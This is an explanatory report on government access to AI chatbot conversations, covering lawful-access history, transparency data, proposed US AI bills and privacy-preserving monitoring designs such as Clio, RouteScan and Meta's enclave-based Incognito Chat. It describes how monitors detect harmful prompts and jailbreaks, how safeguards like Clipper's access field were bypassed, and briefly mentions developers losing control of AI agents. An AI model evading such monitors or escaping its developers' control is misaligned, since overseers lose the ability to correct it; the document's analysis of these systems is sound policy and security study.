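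In January 2025 the British government gave Apple such a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting encrypts iCloud backups with keys held only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read them. The Washington Post revealed the order in February and reported that it covered users worldwide. In response, Apple withdrew the setting from Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

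The United States also objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had served a second notice, this time limited to British users. Apple said it still could not offer the setting in Britain.

Apple never publicly agreed to build a backdoor, and pressure from an ally apparently protected users abroad. But British users lost the protection the order targeted. Apple holds the keys to most of an ordinary iCloud backup, so the government could reach these users' backups with a warrant even though Apple had built nothing new. Most people would never have known why the protection was gone if someone had not told a newspaper.

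US law is less clear. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A developer that designed a chatbot whose conversations it could not read might face the same question.

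### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of government requests they receive. The number of content requests OpenAI reported grew elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, and the number of non-content requests grew almost as fast.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
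| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the companies don't always hand over data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests it received. Agencies make emergency requests without legal process when someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. Anthropic provided data in response to seven of its 20 non-content requests. As of July 2026, the latest report on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) still covered the second half of 2025.

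The table does not include secret national security demands. The US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain the content of conversations, and national security letters to obtain limited information about a user's identity. It allows companies to publish the number of these demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts, so the true number of demands could be anywhere from zero to more than three times its count of ordinary content requests. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, and it publishes the figure after a one-year delay.

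Some omissions are the companies' own choice. OpenAI doesn't report how many preservation requests it receives, although Anthropic does. Neither company counts reverse warrants separately, so a warrant for one suspect's account and a warrant for everybody who typed a certain phrase would each add one to the total. The 20 million conversations in the New York Times case don't appear because the publishers are not a government. Chats that police find on a suspect's phone don't appear either. Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news and found chatbot logs in only 12 court cases over two years, but police don't have to present everything they collect.

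### China's duty to report

China gives AI companies a general duty to report users, while US law mostly leaves the decision to the company. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must warn the user, restrict the service or cut it off, and must also keep the records and report to the authorities. Providers must also report illegal content.

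Illegal content includes much more than violence and fraud. Article 4 prohibits, among other things, material that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, so providers must also look for political speech. Article 19 requires companies to help officials who inspect the service, including by explaining their training data and algorithms and providing technical support.

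The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a duty that isn't specific to AI. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. There is some dispute about how far these articles reach. Chinese officials point out that the same law requires respect for individuals' rights, and that the AI measures forbid companies to keep or pass on users' data unlawfully. But the intelligence law doesn't require agencies to get an independent judge's approval before requesting help, and a company that wanted to refuse would have little hope of defeating a security agency in court.

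The practical difference between the Chinese and American systems may be smaller in an ordinary murder inquiry, where police in either country would probably get the records. It is much larger for a user who criticises the government. A US company can ignore such a conversation, and a judge should reject a warrant based on it, but a Chinese provider that ignores it may be breaking the law.

### Three US bills that would bring inspectors into AI companies

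All three main bills on advanced AI in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. None was law in early December 2026. (Stopping AI by law has other supporters too. In September Senator John Kennedy was preparing a separate "kill switch" bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.)

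The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the bills. Its original version, introduced in July, would have required large developers to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave the checking to independent verification organisations.

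The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model against government safety standards before the developer released it or used it internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

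The safety case for inspectors is that outsiders cannot judge a model they have never seen, and the developer has a financial reason to play down problems. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls for independent monitors to evaluate and report risks, and cites cases in which developers lost control of AI agents. Warrants would work poorly for this purpose because investigators need evidence of a crime to get one, and a developer may have broken no law before releasing a dangerous model.

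An inspector could do most of the work of testing a model without access to user conversations, which would be much less intrusive than China's reporting duty. But some risks show up only in real use, and an evaluator investigating an incident might reasonably ask for conversation logs. A strong law would define when evaluators may see these logs and forbid passing them to the police without a warrant.

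Officials could abuse the power to stop a model in a different way, by threatening to hold up a release unless the company agreed to something unrelated to safety. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that US officials do use their power over AI companies in this way. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent verifiers would at least produce technical findings that a company could cite in its defence. SAFE relies more on the government's own evaluators. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it took effect, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months, so the power to halt a model could arrive before many of the standards that might restrain its use. Delaying that power until the standards were ready would also be dangerous in an emergency, so a short time limit on each order and a quick hearing before a judge would probably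 be a better safeguard.

### How far warrants and courts protect users

The case for relying on ordinary legal process is strongest when investigators already have a suspect. A judge reviews the evidence first, the warrant describes what the company must hand over, and the company can refuse a defective request. Anthropic says it may reject overly broad requests and will normally tell users when someone asks for their data. The records can also be evidence of serious crimes. The prompts the FBI obtained from xAI were such evidence, and xAI could not have supplied them if it had kept no conversations.

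The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that the government may obtain chat logs with a proper warrant. It asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, notify users before complying with a demand, and regularly publish counts that list bulk orders separately. Advance notice matters most, but courts can forbid it, and national security letters usually require secrecy. In those cases, only the company can object on the customer's behalf, and the customer will never find out whether it did.

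Courts are a weaker defence against the other demands. A reverse warrant affects people whom nobody suspects, and its legality is unsettled. An agency can make a company preserve data without a judge's approval. Judges did consider the order in the New York Times case, but the millions of people whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the case. A warrant also protects people only as far as the criminal law does. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist warrants aimed at protesters, or at people seeking an abortion where it is illegal. A judge who applied the probable-cause test correctly might still have to approve some of these warrants.

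The objection that governments can demand whatever a company keeps is therefore largely right, and collecting less protects users more reliably than promising to resist. Google's change to its location data did more to stop geofence warrants than nine years of litigation had. According to CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users*, Proton VPN, which hides its customers' internet addresses, received 47 legally binding requests for user information in the first half of 2026 and had nothing to hand over because it keeps no connection logs. AI companies are often moving toward keeping more data. In the first part of the same study, Christakis (2026) found a provider that stores conversations for five years instead of 30 days if the user agrees to let them be used in training, although users can still delete them sooner.

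Keeping less data can make safety oversight harder. OpenAI could reconsider the Tumbler Ridge account only because it still had the record. A company can reduce this problem by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping those that its reviewers judge dangerous. A reverse warrant would then expose fewer conversations, but it could still expose a harmless one that a reviewer had misread. This approach also works only while the law lets the company delete data. The New York order prevented OpenAI from doing so for several months, and the British order led Apple to withdraw a product that had kept Apple itself from accessing its customers' data.

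## What happened to earlier systems built for lawful access

Governments arranged access to private communications long before AI chatbots were widely used. Most countries require telephone companies to build wiretapping functions into their networks, and in the 1990s the US government tried to build something similar into encryption. Critics predict that others will end up using an access point meant for one authority. Three well-known cases support that prediction to different degrees, though one of them hardly tests it.

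### The Clipper chip

The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed it, had left a way for the police to listen. The method was key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a user's key and gives it to the authorities when the law allows. The plan was as follows:

1. Each chip got its own permanent key at the factory. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and stored them at two agencies, so that neither part was any use alone.
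2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each chip also sent a short block of data, called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police with a warrant would record the call, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their parts.
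5. They would then rebuild the permanent key, use it to recover the temporary key, and decrypt the call.

Splitting each chip's key between two agencies, the Treasury and a standards institute in the Commerce Department, protected callers against a single dishonest official. It protected them much less against the government as a whole, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch. Once the police had a chip's permanent key, the encryption did not prevent them from decrypting other calls they had recorded from the same phone.

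In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the Clipper chip's check on the field that gave police access was too weak. A caller could substitute a field that looked valid but was useless to the police, and still use the NSA's encryption. Controls on AI chips would likewise have to withstand attempts by the chips' owners to bypass them.

The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996. Few people wanted a phone whose keys were held by the US government, and the NSA kept the cipher secret until 1998, so most outside experts could not check it. Officials kept promoting versions of key escrow in which private companies would hold the keys. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) says the government gave up in 2000, under pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and from some US allies.

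Hardly anybody used Clipper, so there was little chance to abuse it. Its history is good evidence that escrow is hard to build and to get people to adopt, but it doesn't show what happens to an access system that runs for years.

### The Greek wiretapping affair

From about August 2004 to March 2005, somebody tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and members of his family, the mayor of Athens, senior defence and foreign ministry officials, and politicians from the governing party and the opposition.

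Vodafone's telephone switches, which connect calls, came with functions for copying a call and sending the copy to the police. Someone turned these functions on without the company's knowledge. Vodafone had not bought the separate software for managing and listing lawful taps, so its engineers had no record of authorised taps to compare with what the switches were doing.

Vodafone learned of the unauthorised software in March 2005 and removed it within days. This ended the wiretapping but also alerted the spies before anyone had identified them. Ten years later, Greek investigators issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy.

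This case supports the critics most directly, because the intruders used the lawful-access function itself to spy. Without it, they would have had to build their own way of copying calls inside the switch, which is much harder. Vodafone's missing list was a second fault, which money could have fixed. Such a list might have exposed the taps sooner, although intruders who could change the switch's software might also have kept their taps off the list.

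### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US carriers to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. In October 2024, newspapers reported that hackers had reached the systems carriers use for these wiretaps. The US government attributes the intrusions to Salt Typhoon, a group it links to China's Ministry of State Security, but China denies involvement.

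The FBI and CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, confirmed much of this in a joint statement that November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. Press accounts said they had also obtained an almost complete list of the phone numbers the US government was tapping. China could learn from such a list which of its spies the United States had and had not discovered.

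By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine affected US carriers. The hackers had obtained records of calls and texts for more than a million users, and had targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the presidential campaign. Later estimates are larger, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the number of compromised companies in the hundreds. T-Mobile avoided the worst of the damage because it was already looking for intruders. Its security chief and three colleagues ended the hackers' access by cutting a cable at a data centre in Washington state.

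Lawful access probably caused a minority of the damage from Salt Typhoon. Fortune (2024) reported that US officials first suspected the hackers of targeting surveillance programmes, but came to think that they wanted wide access to Americans' information. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes, and a spy could steal those even in a country with no wiretapping law. The wiretap systems also exposed information about the investigations themselves. Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence than the Greek affair that an access point lets intruders in, but it is good evidence that intruders will use one if they reach it.

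Reporting in 2026 also points to ordinary neglect. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report for CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that Congress could have prevented the hacks if it had seen the report in time, but this is uncertain because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through one of the main weaknesses it identified. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States after the government had moved to exclude them. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this doesn't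 prove that the carrier helped the hackers. The findings show that a company may keep much of its access after the government formally revokes it.

The government's end of the wiretap system, where the FBI keeps its own copy of what it collects, has proved vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage surveillance. According to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026), the network held the results of taps that log the numbers a phone dials, and personal information about people under investigation. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" in March, as Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports, but did not tell Congress whom it suspected or exactly what the intruder might have taken.

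### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

Blaze was one of fifteen computer scientists and security experts who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015. The FBI's director and Britain's prime minister had both called for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices, and the group wanted to know whether anyone could provide it safely. They objected to making companies redesign their products so that lawful surveillance orders would always succeed, but not to the orders themselves.

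The first part of the argument concerns complexity, and it would hold even if every government and company involved were honest. Any new feature can interact with others in ways its designers did not expect, and this one would have to work across a huge number of apps and devices. It would also undo some existing protections. Many messaging systems now use forward secrecy, creating a new key for each exchange and deleting it afterwards, so that a thief who steals a key today cannot read last year's messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of reading those messages. And because police use the feature in secret, it is hard for outsiders to test. As evidence, Abelson and colleagues cite the NSA's examination of telephone switches with mandatory wiretapping functions, which found security problems in every switch that manufacturers had submitted.

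The second is that access creates concentrated targets. A key that opens everybody's messages is worth far more to a thief than a key that opens one person's. Security engineers would normally keep such a key offline or divide it among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that police want data too quickly for either to be practical. Records of who is under surveillance are valuable too. Chinese hackers broke into Google's systems and looked at its database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the US government was watching. The Salt Typhoon hackers later obtained the same kind of information on a larger scale.

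The third part is about other governments, and the paper treats it as the greatest obstacle. If a company builds access for the FBI, Britain and China can demand it too. Someone would then have to decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to be given access, and what happens when a British company's app has users in China. Better engineering cannot answer these questions. Britain's order to Apple, which reportedly covered users worldwide, lent some support to this concern.

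A design can address one of these problems without addressing the others. Careful engineering reduces the first and dividing a key among several holders reduces the second, but neither does much about the third.

### The case for lawful access

Supporters of lawful access can answer that it already exists and mostly works. US courts have published yearly counts of criminal wiretaps since the late 1960s. Each wiretap needs a judge's approval, and in recent decades judges have usually authorised a few thousand a year. Known cases of hijacked wiretap systems are few by comparison. The police also have a fair complaint, which Kaptchuk describes in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, that even a proper warrant doesn't help them decrypt what they find.

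Official counts include only the taps that went through official channels. The Greek taps ran for months without appearing in any count. In Italy, investigators in 2006 uncovered illegal surveillance of more than 5,000 people, which they believed had begun ten years earlier. Their suspects included a former deputy head of military intelligence and a former security chief at the national phone company, through whose office lawful wiretap requests passed. Because abuse can go undetected for years, the small number of known cases doesn't show that it is rare.

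Supporters of lawful access have also made wrong predictions. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible. Abelson and colleagues note that the government never got key escrow, yet police surveillance became more effective because people began to leave much more data behind. AI companies' records of conversations are a large new source of such data.

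### Access that leaves a public trace

A stolen escrow key is dangerous partly because using it leaves no trace. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021) investigated whether cryptography could prevent police from reading a message until they had published a record of the warrant. Some earlier designs made each decryption expensive, or required police to find randomly chosen people and get their help. Green and colleagues thought police would not accept arbitrary obstacles, and concentrated on making abuse visible.

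Their system has three kinds of participant: users, police and a judge. Before it starts, somebody has to fix its main rules as mathematical functions of a warrant, *w*:

- The policy function, *p*(*w*), equals 1 if the system permits the warrant. It might reject any warrant that would push the year's total above 1,000 targets.
- The transparency function, *t*(*w*), determines what the public learns. It might reveal the type of crime and the number of accounts but not the suspect's name.
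- The scope function, *θ*(*w*, *meta*), equals 1 if the warrant covers a message with the metadata *meta*, such as its sender, recipient and date.

Suppose the police want to read one suspect's future messages. They describe the target in a warrant and send it to a judge, who approves or refuses it. If the judge approves, the police must still activate the warrant before surveillance can start. They do this by posting the transparency information *t*(*w*), a proof that *p*(*w*) = 1, and an encrypted form of the warrant on a public ledger, a record that anyone can read and nobody can quietly alter.

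Before sending a message, every user's app downloads the latest post and produces two encrypted versions of the message. The recipient opens the first with an ordinary private key. The app makes the second by combining the message with the encrypted warrant, so that the police recover the message if *θ*(*w*, *meta*) = 1 and learn nothing about its contents otherwise. The sender cannot see whether the warrant applies, so a suspect gets no warning.

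The police never hold a key that opens everything. Even if they conspire with the judge, they cannot read a message without posting the warrant, and they cannot bypass the policy function. The ledger stores no secret keys, so a hacker who breaks into it cannot steal any.

Reading messages sent before the warrant is much harder. When the sender encrypts such a message, nobody knows whether a warrant will ever cover it, and an ordinary solution would need a master key to all past messages. Green and colleagues instead propose extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with a proof of a certain fact can open it. Here the fact would be that a judge had approved a relevant warrant and the police had published it. Cryptographers doubt that a general form of this encryption can exist. Green and colleagues also proved that any system giving accountable access to past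 messages would imply some version of it, so a different design would not avoid the problem. They suggest that systems for reading old messages may be inherently open to abuse.

The version for future messages can fail in more ordinary ways:

- **The trace can be too vague.** If *t*(*w*) reveals only that some warrant exists, the public cannot tell a murder inquiry from the surveillance of an opposition party. US companies may already publish national security demands only in broad ranges, and a government could insist on the same here.
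- **Nobody may act on it.** A corrupt judge can still approve a bad warrant. Publication helps only if someone reads the ledger and has the power to object.
- **The rules can change.** A state could order the company to release a new version of the app with a looser policy function. This would probably be easier than breaking the cryptography.
- **Suspects can avoid it.** They can encrypt a message with another program before sending it, or use a different app.

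The design also adds complicated cryptography to every message, so it does little to answer the first objection in *Keys Under Doormats*. Nor does it settle which country's judges would have authority. Green and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they are not proposing the system for real use. Their result is still useful because it separates surveillance of future messages, which cryptographers can partly control, from a kind of access they probably cannot.

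### What carries over to AI

An AI company that hosts a chatbot can usually read the conversations it stores, so it does not need escrow. This makes the public-trace design much weaker. In the messaging system, the police cannot decrypt anything without the published warrant, but an employee of a chatbot company can simply copy a conversation and send it to them, and cryptography cannot prevent this. A law requiring a public entry for each demand would be worth having, especially if every entry gave the number of accounts affected, but it would depend on the honesty of the company and of the state that compelled it. Access to old chats is also the kind that Green and colleagues found hardest to make accountable.

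AI companies face almost the same problem of concentrated targets. A company that answers warrants accumulates a list of people the police are interested in, much like the lists that hackers found at Google and the phone carriers. It also has records of which users its own reviewers thought dangerous. Abelson and colleagues warned in 2015 that giving police automated access to a social network would create a vulnerability even with no encryption involved, and the same applies to a chatbot. Having an employee check each warrant and export one account is slower than giving police a portal to log into, but it exposes far less to a hacker.

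The public ledger may be the most useful idea for AI chips. A chip that receives a command only has to check a signature, not decrypt anything. Engineers could make it also check a proof that the command had appeared on a public ledger, without the exotic cryptography that old messages would require. Green and colleagues point out that misusing a stolen signing key may leave evidence, such as a fraudulent certificate, whereas a stolen decryption key can be used undetected. With the ledger check, a thief who used a stolen key to shut down chips would have to post the command publicly.

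That protection has gaps. A state can stop a chip by blocking its licence renewal, which leaves no command to publish. Publicity also matters less for a shutdown than for a wiretap, since the owner notices at once when a chip stops working. The ledger would mainly show who gave the order, which may not help much if the shutdown came during a crisis. An emergency shutdown would also again involve a conflict between acting quickly and dividing the keys.

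The question of other governments is also more pressing for chips than for chatbots, because chips end up in data centres all over the world. Nvidia, which cites Clipper in arguing against off-switches, sells to many buyers who would have as little reason as Clipper's foreign customers to accept a device to which the US government holds the keys. Sharing the keys among several governments might reassure some buyers, but those governments would have to agree on when to shut down a chip. No escrow proposal of the 1990s led even two countries that distrusted each other to agree on when to decrypt a phone call.

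## Monitoring when the operator cannot read the conversation

A company cannot hand over a conversation it cannot read, so making conversations unreadable to the company is one of the stronger protections against compelled access. But it also removes the record that reviewers, investigators and the police use. Some designs hide the text only from the company's analysts or from an outside auditor, while the company itself can still read it.

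### Studying conversations in groups

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and records a few features, such as the language and a short summary of what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
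2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that might identify someone.

An analyst sees only the descriptions and the size of each group. To test whether the groups were accurate, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The researchers also checked each step for private information and found almost none in the final descriptions. Claude did much of that checking too, so it could miss the same kind of detail it had missed earlier.

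Groups of conversations can reveal misuse that no single chat would. Clio found a set of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although each conversation looked fairly ordinary. Anthropic also compares the groups with its classifiers' output to find harmless subjects that the classifiers flag too often and harmful ones that they miss. Since 2025, Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude.

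Clio protects users from curious employees and careless publication, but hardly at all from a state. Claude needs the full text of conversations to write the summaries, and Anthropic still keeps that text under its usual retention rules. A government with a warrant can ask for it. In safety investigations, a few authorised employees can also trace a group of conversations back to accounts. A government could ask which accounts belong to a group, such as people discussing a banned protest, and Clio would make that request easier to fulfil.

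### Watching the chips instead of the text

Monitoring is harder for an outside auditor, because a company may not want to give a regulator its customers' conversations, or even summaries of them. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu et al., 2026) proposes giving the regulator measurements from the chips instead.

RouteScan works on mixture-of-experts models, a design many large models now use. Each layer of such a model contains smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each word or piece of a word. Different prompts use the experts in different proportions. This leaves a trace on the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs the model, because the GPU assigns more threads, or small units of work, to experts that are used more. RouteScan counts these threads while the model processes the prompt, before it starts to reply.

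Let *n*(*l*, *e*) be the work that the GPU does for expert *e* in layer *l*. RouteScan divides it by the total for the layer:

*p*(*l*, *e*) = *n*(*l*, *e*) / Σ *n*(*l*, *e′*)

Using shares instead of totals reduces the effect of the prompt's length. RouteScan also measures how widely each layer spreads its work by calculating the effective number of experts, exp(*H*), where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* is the entropy of the shares. For four experts, this number is 4 if their shares are equal and about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. A simple linear classifier then combines the most reliable of these measurements into a risk score for the prompt.

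Lv and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models and two kinds of GPU. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version that replaced the dangerous words, so that the classifier could not rely on sentence structure. They then trained it on several collections of prompts and tested it on one it had not seen. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The results ranged from 0.92 to just under 1. At a fixed threshold, RouteScan classified between 85% and 98% of prompts correctly. It also did well on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards) that were missing from its training data. The lowest AUROC on these was 0.954, in a test where accuracy was only 85%.

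These are impressive results for a system that never reads the text, but they would not be good enough for policing individual users. About half of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts would raise 500,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless conversations, and the auditor could not dismiss them by reading the text. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, since ordinary prompts look less like harmful ones than the specially written twins do, but Lv and colleagues did not measure this. RouteScan also stops measuring before the reply, so it cannot detect whether the model refused. The auditor has to trust the company to send genuine measurements.

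The measurements hide most of the text. In a test with synthetic medical prompts, an attacker trying to reconstruct the prompts never recovered an exact name, date, age or condition. But in another test, a detector could partly tell whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of about 0.75 even on types of request it had not seen. The signal is weak, since the detector was right only about half the time at high confidence, but it shows that the measurements carry information about a prompt's subject as well as its harmfulness. A government with enough labelled examples could try to train the same kind of detector on political speech.

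RouteScan hides text from the auditor, but the company can still read all of it. It would be hard to use with a system that the company cannot read, because Nvidia's confidential mode blocks outside access to the GPU performance counters that RouteScan relies on. Nvidia treats these measurements as a possible leak because they can reveal information about what the GPU is processing, which is much the same reason Lv and colleagues find them useful.

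### One message through Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its chatbot, Meta AI, that Meta says it cannot read. It runs on Private Processing, a system that Meta first used for summarising WhatsApp messages and suggesting replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last revised in October 2026, explains the system in detail. Suppose that a user asks about a worrying medical symptom:

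1. The phone obtains an anonymous token from Meta. This proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one.
2. The phone sends an encrypted request through a relay run by Fastly, a separate company. Fastly knows the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta, which checks the token and picks a server without knowing who is asking.
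3. The server identifies its software through remote attestation, which its AMD processor signs. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD and that Cloudflare, another outside company, has entered the software's fingerprint in a log. If a check fails, the phone does not send the question.
4. The phone and the server's trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, agree on a temporary key. The phone encrypts the question with it. Meta's other computers carry the encrypted text but do not have the key.
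5. Inside the enclave, software decrypts the question, passes it to the language model and encrypts the reply. If the work involves several enclaves, they check one another in the same way.
6. The enclave stores nothing once it has answered. The phone sends the earlier part of the conversation again with each new question, and the conversation disappears when the user closes the chat.

Web search is an exception. To get recent information, the model writes a search query, which the enclave sends unencrypted to Meta, and Meta forwards it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. It doesn't attach the user's identity, and the user can see the queries or turn search off. But a query's content can identify somebody, for instance if it combines a rare disease with the name of a small town.

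Incognito Chat closely resembles an idea that the law professor Theodore Christakis had proposed two months earlier under the name Sealed Mode. A provider offering Sealed Mode would not train on the conversations or use them for advertising. Nobody would review them, apart from narrow exceptions that the user agreed to. The provider would delete them quickly, keep any personalisation inside the sealed system, and back all this with cryptography instead of a promise. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, judge that Meta's design meets nearly all of this and is stricter than the proposal on personalisation, because the chatbot remembers nothing between sessions. (Meta's documents don't discuss advertising, but a company cannot target advertisements using text that it cannot read.)

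Christakis thinks the right level of encryption depends on where people use the chatbot, so he doesn't argue that every chatbot should work this way. WhatsApp had already promised that it could not read messages between users, and a chatbot inside the app whose conversations could be read undermined that promise. ChatGPT and Claude are separate services whose users were never promised this, so their makers have more freedom to choose.

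### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Confer

Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. The device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. The main difference from Meta's system is that Apple designs its own server chips. Users therefore have to trust fewer companies, but a state could also defeat the system by coercing fewer of them.

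A sealed chatbot can still keep a user's chat history. Confer, a chatbot from Signal co-creator Moxie Marlinspike, processes messages in an enclave and stores the history encrypted with a key that only the user's own devices can produce. Users keep the history they would lose with Incognito Chat, but a safety team still can't read the conversations, and a warrant served on Confer would produce only encrypted text. Police who seized an unlocked phone might learn more from Confer than from Incognito Chat, since there would be a history to find.

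### What the security reviews found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before it extended the system to full conversations. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes some of the worst:

- The server loaded some configuration data after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used this to run extra code that copied messages, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine.
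- The attestation contained no fresh random number. Somebody who broke into one enclave once could have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a fake server.
- The phone relied on the server's own statement about which security updates it had installed, so a compromised server could have lied.

Meta fixed all three. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect private AI conversations, but only if the developer gets hundreds of details right.

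NCC Group (2025) examined the message-summary service and found nothing in the source code that would let Meta get around the limits on what it does with messages. According to Christakis and Swire, the review took 115 person-days and supported Meta's claim that the service stores nothing. NCC Group also noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together, and that the whole system depends on AMD and Nvidia hardware with an imperfect security record. Researchers have publicly broken hardware protections of this kind.

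Both reviews are reassuring about the basic design, but they also show how easily it can fail. The faults in the fingerprinting process were especially serious because a phone could carry out every check correctly and still send its messages to a compromised server. Both firms did their reviews in 2025, before Meta announced Incognito Chat, so neither tested the new feature, which has more complicated conversations and web search.

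### What a sealed chatbot can still moderate

Christakis and Swire's phrase for the effect on the provider, "cannot read, cannot moderate", is only partly true, because the software inside the enclave can read everything. Meta can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the training has the same effect inside an enclave as outside. Separate classifiers can block a prompt or a reply. Meta's technical paper gives little detail about them, but it mentions models that classify their inputs, and the list of logged software includes thresholds for "integrity checks". According to the head of WhatsApp, the chatbot declines some requests and redirects others (Quartz, 2026). The feature accepted only text at launch, which avoids the problem of abusive images for now.

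Most other safety work needs a person, a record or both:

| Safety task | Ordinary hosted chatbot | Sealed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | Yes | Yes, inside the enclave |
| Have a person review a suspicious chat | Yes | Only if a user reports it |
| Notice a pattern over several sessions | Yes | No |
| Ban a user for what they wrote | Yes | Not without a report |
| Alert the police | Yes | Not without a report |
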